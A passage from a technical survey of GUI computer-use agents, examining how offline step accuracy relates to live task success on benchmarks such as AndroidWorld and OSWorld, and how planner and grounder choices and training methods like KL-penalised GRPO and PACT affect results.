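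Agents with a large general-purpose planner tend to complete more tasks than other agents with similar or higher step accuracy. GPT-4.1, paired with a separate grounder, matched 57.5% of the phone steps and completed 37.4% of the AndroidWorld tasks. Yang and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model matched slightly more steps, 59.3%, but completed 29.6% of the tasks. On websites, GPT-4o with a grounder matched 36.2% of recorded steps and completed 24.3% of live tasks, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 44.9% and completed 13.5%. SeeAct showed the same advantage over a model trained on recordings.

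Task success is hard to measure on live websites. Yang and colleagues had two models judge each run and averaged the verdicts to get their scores above. For GPT-4o with a grounder, one judge counted 18.7% of tasks as complete and the other 30.0%.

### An offline test built to predict success

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentNetBench, an offline test meant as a cheaper and more repeatable alternative to running agents online. It contains 100 recorded tasks from Windows and macOS, averaging 17.6 steps each. Annotators listed several acceptable actions for each step, so the test rejects fewer valid actions. Clicks must land inside the target box, and the agent must end the task at exactly the right step. The test scores typed text by edit distance.

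Five models have both an AgentNetBench score and a success rate on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 15 steps. The table gives both in percent.

| Model | Step accuracy | Correct endings | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 41.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 50.5 | 4.4 |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 73.1 | 80.0 | 26.0 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 44.3 | 24.3 |
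| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 55.7 | 29.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that task success follows a power law, which means that it is proportional to step accuracy raised to a fixed power. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a law of this kind, with the number of steps as the exponent. Fitting a power law to the five pairs in the table gives

$$\text{task success} \approx 8.4 \times (\text{step accuracy})^{12.8}$$

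This curve is too uncertain to use for forecasts. It predicts 42% task success for OpenCUA-32B, which completed 29.7% of tasks, and it passes 100% task success at a step accuracy of about 85%. The data form two groups, with general-purpose models at 3% to 4% task success and specialised agents at 24% to 30%, and almost any rising curve would fit two such groups fairly well.

Within the specialised group, OpenCUA-7B has higher step accuracy than OpenAI's agent but completes slightly fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that their models have an advantage offline because they trained on similar recordings with the same set of actions. The difference in correct endings may be another reason, since an agent that stops too early fails the task however accurate its clicks were. OpenAI's agent recognised the right moment to stop in 80% of tasks and OpenCUA-7B in 44%, but this gap has little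 effect on average step accuracy because endings make up less than 8% of the recorded actions.

The 15-step limit also makes the offline score look more predictive. An offline test can't measure how well agents recover from mistakes, so Wang and colleagues chose a low limit that leaves little room for recovery. But they say that most OSWorld tasks need more than 15 actions. With 15 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenCUA-32B were almost level, at 31.2% and 29.7%. With 50 steps, Claude reached 43.9% and OpenCUA-32B reached 34.1%.

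Scores on fixed screenshots also can't predict how a model's results will vary when it repeats the same task. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller OpenCUA model on OSWorld 16 times without random sampling. A single run completed about 20% of the tasks, but 39% were completed in at least one of the runs. Tiny differences between the runs, such as the system date, were enough to change the outcome.

### The same tasks on recordings and on phones

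*UItron* compares offline and online scores on Chinese phone apps. Its developers recorded 109 tasks totalling 545 steps, an average of five per task. For the online score, they ran the 86 tasks that worked reliably, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had completed each one. The table also shows step accuracy raised to the fifth power, to represent five steps. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Steps matched | Five steps multiplied | Whole recordings matched | Tasks completed online |
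| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

Multiplying step accuracies predicts the strict offline scores to within about five points. A 6.7-point gap in step accuracy becomes an 18-point gap over whole recordings. The ranking is the same online, but every score is higher, which the developers attribute to agents recovering from errors.

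Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B gives a clean measure of that difference, which is 9.6 points. For their own models, the developers used versions with extra reinforcement learning in the online tests but not in the offline ones. The online set also leaves out tasks that ran into login problems. (None of the task percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 109 or 86, so the number of tasks behind each score is uncertain.)

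### Changing only the planner

Yang and colleagues replaced the planner in a two-model agent and kept the grounder, UGround-7B from Gou and colleagues. The table gives step accuracy with high-level instructions and task success on AndroidWorld. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, but the success percentages correspond to 115.

| Planner | Step accuracy (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | – | 20.9 |
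| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.8 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 48.7 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the number of completed tasks from 43 to 56, with the same specialised grounder still finding the click positions. With GLM-4.1V-9B, a much smaller open model, the agent completed only 24 tasks, compared with 21 when GLM-4.1V-9B chose its own click positions, so the grounder helped it very little.

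Ranking the models by step accuracy correctly puts GPT-5 first as a planner but gets the order of the others wrong. GPT-5-mini had the lowest step accuracy of the four OpenAI models but completed four more tasks than GPT-4.1, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the platform. On live websites, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 tied at 29.7%, ahead of GPT-4o at 24.3%.

### Changing only the grounder

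Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, kept GPT-4o as the planner and changed the grounder. They trained new grounders, called Jedi, by supervised fine-tuning on a dataset with 4 million new synthetic examples. GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks. With a limit of 15 steps, it completed 17.0% with the earlier grounder Aguvis-72B, 22.4% with Jedi-3B and 22.7% with Jedi-7B.

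The first improvement is large because GPT-4o was very poor at clicking the right target. *UItron* lists its score on the original ScreenSpot as 18.3%. Replacing Jedi-3B with Jedi-7B raised task success by only 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs, even though Jedi-7B scored more than three points higher on each of ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G.

Xie and colleagues' headline gain, from 5% to 27%, comes partly from a longer limit of 100 steps, which added 4.3 points. In the conference version of the paper, they instead report a gain from 23% to 51%. These figures match the results in *GTA1* for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, alone and with Jedi-7B. So with the same grounder and 100-step limit, changing the planner from GPT-4o to o3 raised success from 27% to 51%. Part of that increase may come from the move to OSWorld-Verified, but the scores of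 the agents tested on both versions of the benchmark changed by only −0.7 to +7.9 points.

GTA1 also pairs o3 and GPT-5 with its own grounders, trained with the point-in-box reward. The table shows grounding accuracy and success on OSWorld-Verified, both in percent. The OSWorld-G scores use reworded instructions that require less knowledge of the software.

| Grounder | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | Tasks with o3 | Tasks with GPT-5 |
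| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (planner clicks) | – | – | 23.0 | – |
| Jedi-7B | 39.5 | 63.8 | 51.0 | – |
| GTA1-7B | 50.1 | 67.7 | 53.1 | 61.0 |
| GTA1-32B | 63.6 | 72.2 | 55.4 | 63.4 |

GTA1-7B's 2.1-point lead over Jedi-7B may come from sampling rather than better grounding. At each step, the GTA1 agent samples several proposed actions and has a judge model choose one. On the original OSWorld, sampling eight proposals instead of one raised success from 41.3% to 43.4% with 50 steps and from 43.4% to 45.2% with 100 steps. If the Jedi agent used a single proposal, sampling could explain nearly all of the lead, even though GTA1-7B scores 10.6 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro.

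Comparing the two GTA1 grounders removes this problem. The larger one scores 13.5 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro and 4.5 points higher on OSWorld-G. It raised task success on OSWorld by 2.3 points with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5, and on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks, by 3.3 and 1.4 points. The OSWorld gains are only eight or nine tasks each, so any one of these results could be chance, but all four were positive. Better grounding probably helped, though task success rose by far less than the grounding scores.

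Changing the planner from o3 to GPT-5 added about eight points on OSWorld-Verified with either grounder. On WindowsAgentArena, the same change raised the score by 1.3 points with the smaller grounder and lowered it by 0.6 with the larger one, so a stronger planner is not always the more valuable upgrade.

### When clicking limits success and when planning does

A simple model explains why the benefit of a better grounder varies so much. Suppose a planner would complete a share P of its tasks if every click landed, each task needs ten clicks, the grounder hits with probability g, and one miss ruins the task. Then

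$$P(\text{success}) = P \cdot g^{10}$$

At g = 0.5, even a perfect planner would complete only 0.1% of tasks, so grounding limits success. Raising g from 0.95 to 0.97 multiplies success by 1.23 for any planner. That adds about four points if P is 0.3 and about 11 if P is 0.8, so better clicks help a better planner more. The Jedi-7B results fit this. The model added 22 points to GPT-4o and 28 to o3, although the two gains come from different versions of OSWorld.

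Real agents gain less from the last few points of accuracy than this model predicts, because they can often notice a missed click and try again. Misses also tend to fall on unusual controls, and an agent that never has to edit a drawing in professional software is not held back by failing the ScreenSpot-Pro items that test this. Wang and colleagues found that success on OSWorld tracked scores on OSWorld-G more closely than scores on the two ScreenSpot tests. They attribute this to OSWorld-G's screenshots coming from the same operating system as OSWorld, Ubuntu Linux.

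Agents with similar grounding scores can differ widely in task success, which shows how much the rest of the agent matters. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 42.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 64.2% on OSWorld-G, close to Jedi-7B on both. Acting alone, it completed 27.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, while Jedi-7B with o3 as planner completed 51.0%. Wang and colleagues report a larger relative gap between Qwen2.5-VL-32B and an OpenCUA model built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B. The two score 46.5% and 45.7% on OSWorld-G with the original instructions, but they completed 3.9% and 23.0% of OSWorld tasks. In *PACT*, two training variants had identical grounding scores on phones but differed by almost eight points on AndroidWorld.

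Planning can also improve while grounding accuracy stays about the same. GTA1's developers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl, one with written reasoning and one without. The two were about equally accurate at grounding on AndroidControl's test set, but the version with reasoning completed 44% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 39% for the other.

Planning and grounding aren't sharply separate, because the planner writes the instruction that the grounder receives. Xie and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld-G instructions to describe what the target looks like. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. *GTA1* reports that the rewritten instructions raised Jedi-7B's score from 54.1% to 63.8% and GTA1-7B's from 55.1% to 67.7%. The two grounders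 were only one point apart with the original wording, so a planner that describes its target well can improve clicking more than a new grounder would.

A grounder also can't correct a planner's request for something that isn't on the screen. OSWorld-G includes 54 such instructions, for example to open Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible. Jedi-7B identified 7.4% of them as impossible, and UI-TARS-72B identified none. In the other cases, the grounder would output a position anyway, and the planner would have to detect the error from the next screenshot. The point-in-box reward can't teach a grounder to refuse, because every training example has a target box.

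A developer can find out which part limits an agent by having a person take over one part's work. Runs in which a person identified the elements for SeeAct suggest that better grounding could have fixed at most about a fifth of its failures. This kind of test is more informative than a grounding benchmark because it uses the clicks the agent's own tasks require.

### What OSWorld scores mean now

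These experiments used agents that are now far behind the best. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% on OSWorld-Verified, and GTA1-32B with GPT-5 reached 63.4%. By August 2026, the best scores were about 86% to 90%. If a task takes 15 actions and any mistake makes it fail, 90% success requires a step accuracy of 99.3%. The best agents must therefore choose and execute actions very reliably, recover from most of their mistakes, or finish in fewer steps.

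OSWorld is harder to interpret as a test of clicking because some of its tasks need little graphical interaction, as the research group Epoch AI found. Even in ordinary desktop programs, an agent can sometimes avoid the mouse. Wang and colleagues describe a task that asks the agent to reopen the last closed browser tab. Their model sometimes used a keyboard shortcut, which took one step and no grounding, and sometimes went through the history menu, which took many steps.

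A higher OSWorld score can thus come from more accurate clicks or from a planner that needs fewer of them. To separate the two, a developer could group success rates by the number of clicks each run required, or rerun the tasks with shortcuts and the command line disabled. If a new grounder helps only on runs with many clicks, that would be good evidence that the gain came from the click reward rather than better planning.

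## Training changes that help step gains carry over to tasks

Besides replacing a planner or a grounder, a developer can change how step rewards train a single model. The aim is to prevent a familiar failure in which the reward keeps rising during training but the model gets no better, or even gets worse, at finishing tasks.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

Yang and colleagues ran GRPO on recorded steps with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised checkpoint. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training reward rose almost identically either way, but without the penalty, accuracy on AndroidControl's high-level steps and success on AndroidWorld tasks declined as training went on. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over different answers, also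 fell sharply.

The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model in percent. "Four attempts" means that at least one of four answers matched the recorded action.

| KL coefficient | AndroidControl, one attempt | AndroidControl, four attempts | Multimodal-Mind2Web, one attempt | AndroidWorld tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before GRPO | 44.5 | 64.6 | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| 0 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 43.8 | 21.7 |
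| 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 42.7 | 25.2 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 43.4 | 21.7 |
| 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 41.4 | 20.0 |

Training without the penalty made the model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely than before training to produce the recorded action in four attempts. Its answers for each screen had become less varied. That is a disadvantage in a running app, where an agent has to try a different action when a tap does nothing.

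The differences on AndroidWorld are small. The best setting completed 29 of 115 tasks, compared with 25 without the penalty and 23 with the strongest penalty. A second pair of runs, which started from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, also differed by four tasks (24 with the penalty and 20 without). GRPO without the penalty beat the supervised model, which completed 15 tasks, so the penalty accounts for only part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

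Yang and colleagues also tested whether step accuracy predicts task success among checkpoints saved during training. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. If these figures are right, step accuracy accounts for 79% of the variation in task success with the penalty and 40% without it, so developers who train with the penalty would be better able to pick a good checkpoint by its offline step accuracy.

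The gap between the two correlations is uncertain. The reported p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group, which gives overlapping 95% intervals of roughly 0.68 to 0.97 and 0.15 to 0.87. These intervals are too narrow because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. Each group also mixes two model sizes, which alone would raise the correlation if the larger model does better on both tests.

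### Why limiting drift helps

A KL penalty limits two quantities that the bound on task success explained earlier depends on: how often the agent chooses valid actions that the recording lacks (η) and how much the screens it sees differ from the recorded ones (C).

Suppose the KL divergence from the starting model is at most ε on every screen. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of actions can then change by at most

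$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

If ε is 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. An agent that chose valid unrecorded actions 70% of the time can't drop to 10%, as in the earlier example where the match rate doubled and success fell from 90% to 50%. The same inequality limits the benefit of training, because the probability of the recorded action can't rise by more than 10 points either. This may be why the strongest penalty in the table did poorly. (In practice the penalty is a cost and not a hard limit, so the model can move further if the reward is worth it.)

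A model that acts much like its starting point should also visit similar screens. Hu and colleagues explain why this matters: the expected number of imitation mistakes grows in proportion to the number of steps, but once mistakes lead to unfamiliar screens, the total cost can grow with the square of that number in the worst case. Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the difference in screens:

$$C \le C_{\text{start}} + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}$$

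Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is the share of the rarest recorded screen. The formula supports the direction of the argument, but it is far too loose to use for choosing a coefficient. With 40,000 equally common screens, ten steps and ε at 0.02, it lets C grow by 80,000.

Training on single clicks, which have one target and no next screen, doesn't need this penalty. When Yang and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 grounding examples, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro rose for about 200 updates and then levelled off without declining. Without a penalty, the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks was about 0.98. *GuirlVG* likewise found that a much weaker penalty improved grounding. Omitting the penalty, as many grounding papers do, therefore seems sensible for grounding, but it is a risky default for training on high-level instructions.

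### Weaker penalties for mismatches

The KL penalty restrains every update. Yang and colleagues also tried to weaken only the updates most likely to punish valid actions. If $p$ is the share of a group's samples that match the recorded action, they multiply every negative advantage in that group by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa p,\ 1)$$

and leave positive advantages alone. With a positive κ, mismatches count for less when few samples match, because some of them may be valid alternatives. When most samples match, a mismatch is more likely to be a real error and keeps its full weight. The obvious difficulty is that few samples also match when the model simply doesn't know what to do, and the rule treats both cases alike.

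The 4-billion-parameter model was trained with $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1.5$. In the earlier dark-mode example, two of eight samples match, so the factor is 0.875 and the advantage of each search tap changes from −0.58 to −0.51. The update still discourages the search tap, which is a valid action, but slightly less than before.

Yang and colleagues chose different settings for each model size. In groups of eight, they have the following effects.

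| Model size | Factor before the cap at 1 | Groups that the rule changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 0.9 + 0.5p | One match: penalties × 0.96 |
| 4 billion | 0.5 + 1.5p | One match: × 0.69; two matches: × 0.88 |
| 7 billion | 1.4 − 0.5p | Seven matches: × 0.96 |
| 8 billion | 0.5 + 2p | One match: × 0.75 |

For two of the four models the rule does almost nothing. The 7-billion-parameter model also uses a negative κ, which reverses the original reasoning.

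The published test used the 4-billion-parameter model, where the rule has the most effect. Task success rose from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 22.2% to 24.4% on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 tasks on locally hosted websites. Step accuracy rose by 2.5 points on AndroidControl's high-level instructions and fell by 1.3 points on its low-level ones.

The AndroidWorld gain is four tasks, 49 instead of 45. Suppose the two versions had different outcomes on 12 tasks, and the new one completed eight of them and the old one the other four. If each version were equally likely to succeed on each of those 12 tasks, the new one would complete at least eight 19% of the time. The WebArena-Lite-v2 scores are averages over four runs, which reduces the effect of variation between test runs, but each version apparently comes from a single training run.

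An experiment with constant factors suggests that weakening all penalties is harmful, but it is not good evidence that adapting them helps. Multiplying every negative advantage by 0.75 or 0.9 gave the 3-billion-parameter model 19.1% and 20.0% on AndroidWorld, compared with 25.2% for what Yang and colleagues list as the adaptive rule. But at this size the adaptive factor is almost always 1, and the same scores appear in their KL experiment, which apparently ran without the rule.

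### Mixing in grounding examples

Adding grounding examples improved the 4-billion-parameter model's clicks but lowered its step accuracy on recorded websites. Yang and colleagues ran the same test on their 8-billion-parameter model. For both models, they mixed 20,000 examples from GTA1's training data with their own 40,000 steps from longer tasks, and used the same reward throughout. The table gives accuracy in percent.

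| Test | 4B, task steps only | 4B, mixed | 8B, task steps only | 8B, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 54.3 | 61.4 | 54.1 | 59.9 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 49.1 | 43.9 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| AndroidControl, high-level | 59.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| AndroidControl, low-level | 87.7 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 86.4 |

Both models became better at grounding, but their losses on other tests were less consistent. The smaller model lost 5.2 points on recorded websites, about two thirds of what its training had added to the base model's 41.2%. The larger model lost 0.8 points there and got worse on phones instead. AndroidControl, the phone test, has a small test set, so changes of up to four points on it could be chance. The smaller model's loss on websites is clearly larger than sampling error, because that test has over 3,300 steps.

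Grounding examples give no practice in choosing a next step. If the runs were equally long, the mixture also left less training time for examples that give that practice. Yang and colleagues describe this as competition between spatial accuracy and decision-making.

All five tests use fixed screens, so it is unknown whether the mixed models would complete fewer tasks. However, task success can rise with little change in grounding. Over its full training, the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on task steps gained 0.6 points of accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 and 1.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, while the number of AndroidWorld tasks it completed rose from 31 to 45.

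### Protecting a correct plan from a wrong action

When an action is wrong, GRPO also penalizes the reasoning before it. Cai and colleagues designed PACT for answers in which the reasoning is right but the action contradicts it. In one example, a model wrote that it would tap a visible "+" button in Pinterest, then output a command to launch the app. Ordinary GRPO would make both the plan and the command less likely. Rewarding agreement between plan and action isn't a safe fix, because a model could earn that reward by changing its plan to fit the wrong action.

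PACT leaves the reward as it is and changes how training uses these answers.

1. A program searches the last four sentences of the reasoning for one explicit next action, such as a click at stated coordinates or a scroll in a stated direction.
2. It checks that this plan matches the recorded action, that the model's actual action doesn't earn full credit, and that the plan and the actual action disagree. All three must hold.
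3. If the answer's advantage is negative, the program sets it to zero for the tokens that state the plan. The action and the rest of the reasoning keep the negative value.
4. The program then writes the recorded action after the model's own reasoning, and trains the model to prefer it to the wrong action.

The last step adds this loss:

$$L_{\text{repair}} = \sum_i w_i\left[\log p(a_i^- \mid x_i, z_i) - \log p(a_i^+ \mid x_i, z_i)\right]$$

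Here $x_i$ is the screen, instruction and history, $z_i$ is the model's reasoning, $a_i^-$ is the wrong action and $a_i^+$ is the recorded one. The weight $w_i$ is larger when the model favours the wrong action more strongly than its starting checkpoint did. Unlike GRPO, this loss can teach the model an action that none of the samples contained.

Cai and colleagues trained four versions of a 9-billion-parameter model from the same supervised checkpoint, with the same 10,000 phone steps, reward, KL coefficient and number of updates. The first used ordinary GRPO. The second added the repair to any eligible wrong action, whether or not the plan was correct. The third applied the repair only when the plan was correct, and the fourth, full PACT, also added the protection. The table gives results in percent, with the number of completed tasks in brackets. Step accuracy is calculated from their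 counts of matching actions on 8,444 recorded screens.

| Training | ScreenSpot-v2, phone | AndroidControl, high-level steps | Plan and action agree | AndroidWorld tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 91.82 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 60.34 (70) |
| Repair of any wrong action | 96.01 | 62.8 | 80.0 | 61.21 (71) |
| Repair after a correct plan | 95.41 | 60.9 | 86.4 | 62.93 (73) |
| Repair and protection (PACT) | 96.01 | 63.3 | 89.7 | 68.97 (80) |

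The simplest repair hit 21 more targets than GRPO and completed one more task. Full PACT hit as many targets as the simplest repair, 481 of 501, but completed nine more tasks. Unlike the published models compared earlier, these versions shared the same base model, data and test set-up, so something that the grounding score doesn't measure clearly affected task success. Step accuracy was not a much better guide, since the version with the lowest step accuracy completed the second-most tasks.

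A difference of nine tasks out of 116 is modest, and each version had only one training run. If the simplest repair and full PACT had different outcomes on 21 tasks and PACT won 15, chance alone would give it at least that many wins about 4% of the time. Separately trained desktop versions finished in the same order on OSWorld, completing 151, 152, 157 and 163 of 369 tasks, which supports the ranking. The size of PACT's advantage is uncertain, but these results make it hard to argue that the grounding score determines task success. ScreenSpot-v2 is also nearly saturated at 96%, so it could miss differences on harder clicks.

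The simplest repair may have helped so little because it trains the model to take the recorded action even when its reasoning led to a different plan. Agreement between plan and action fell from 83.7% to 80.0%. Ignoring the plan can raise the score on recorded screens, but in a running app, an agent uses its reasoning to decide how to handle unexpected screens, and that reasoning doesn't help if the action ignores it.

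Two small tests separate the effects of repair and protection. Cai and colleagues took 23 screens where the GRPO model had planned correctly but wrongly launched an app. They gave each version of the model the GRPO model's reasoning and had it write only the action. The GRPO model got 13 right this time, and the three repaired versions got 22 or 23. So repair alone was enough to make the model carry out a good plan.

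In the other test, the models wrote their own reasoning on 30 screens where GRPO's plan and action had conflicted. PACT produced a correct plan on 23 of them, and the version without protection did so on 19. PACT followed a correct plan with a valid, matching action on 19 screens, and the other version did so on 13. On one of these screens, a pop-up covered a shopping app's search field. PACT closed the pop-up, while the other version tried to type into the covered field.

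PACT adds only about 2% to training time, but it counts a plan as correct only if the plan matches the one action stored in the recording. It therefore doesn't protect other plans that would also work.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Training on recordings never lets a model see the results of its own actions. Hu and colleagues call this offline reinforcement learning, as opposed to online learning in a running environment, and describe hybrid methods that combine them. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* describes an agent whose training includes a stage of step rewards and then a stage on whole tasks:

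1. Supervised fine-tuning on screen understanding and grounding.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on multi-step phone tasks, with a small share of grounding data.
3. GRPO on grounding, with the point-in-box and format rewards.
4. Online reinforcement learning on whole phone tasks.

In the last stage, the model attempts each task 16 times on virtual phones, with up to 50 steps per attempt. A program checks the final state where it can, and a judge model assesses the more complicated tasks. Together they agree with human judgments 83% of the time. The model gets a reward for completing the task, minus a penalty for repeating the same actions in a loop. If all 16 attempts fail, the developers add an earlier successful attempt so the group still provides a learning signal.

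This stage has no KL penalty, which is consistent with the reasons for using one on recorded steps. A check of the final result can credit any valid route, so training no longer pushes the agent towards one recorded action. The agent also trains on screens it reaches itself.

The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro and success on AndroidWorld, both in percent.

| Size | ScreenSpot-Pro, base model | ScreenSpot-Pro, finished | AndroidWorld, base model | AndroidWorld, before online training | AndroidWorld, finished |
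| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 41.9 | 57.4 | 36.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| 8B | 49.9 | 65.8 | 47.6 | 64.7 | 70.7 |
| 32B | 54.9 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 69.8 | 73.3 |

Most of the improvement on AndroidWorld came before online training, which added another 3.5 to 6 points. It's unclear how much of either gain comes from the step rewards, because the published comparison labels its starting point "SFT", which could mean before or after the grounding stage. The supervised stage probably accounts for much of the earlier gain, because its data included successful attempts by earlier versions of the model and so already contained some experience from live apps.

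More interaction during the last stage of training improved the results. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% when training attempts were limited to 15 steps and 70.7% when they could run to 50. Increasing the number of virtual phones running in parallel from 32 to 512 raised the score from 65.5% to the same 70.7%. Standard GRPO, without the repetition penalty, the added successes or a schedule that moves from easy tasks to hard ones, reached 66.5%. Step rewards avoid the expense of running these phones, which is a good reason to use them first.

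The finished model's step accuracy is a poor predictor of its task success. MAI-UI-8B matched 69.1% of AndroidControl's high-level steps, compared with the 74.4% listed for UI-TARS-7B, but it completed 70.7% of AndroidWorld tasks, more than twice UI-TARS-7B's 33.0%.
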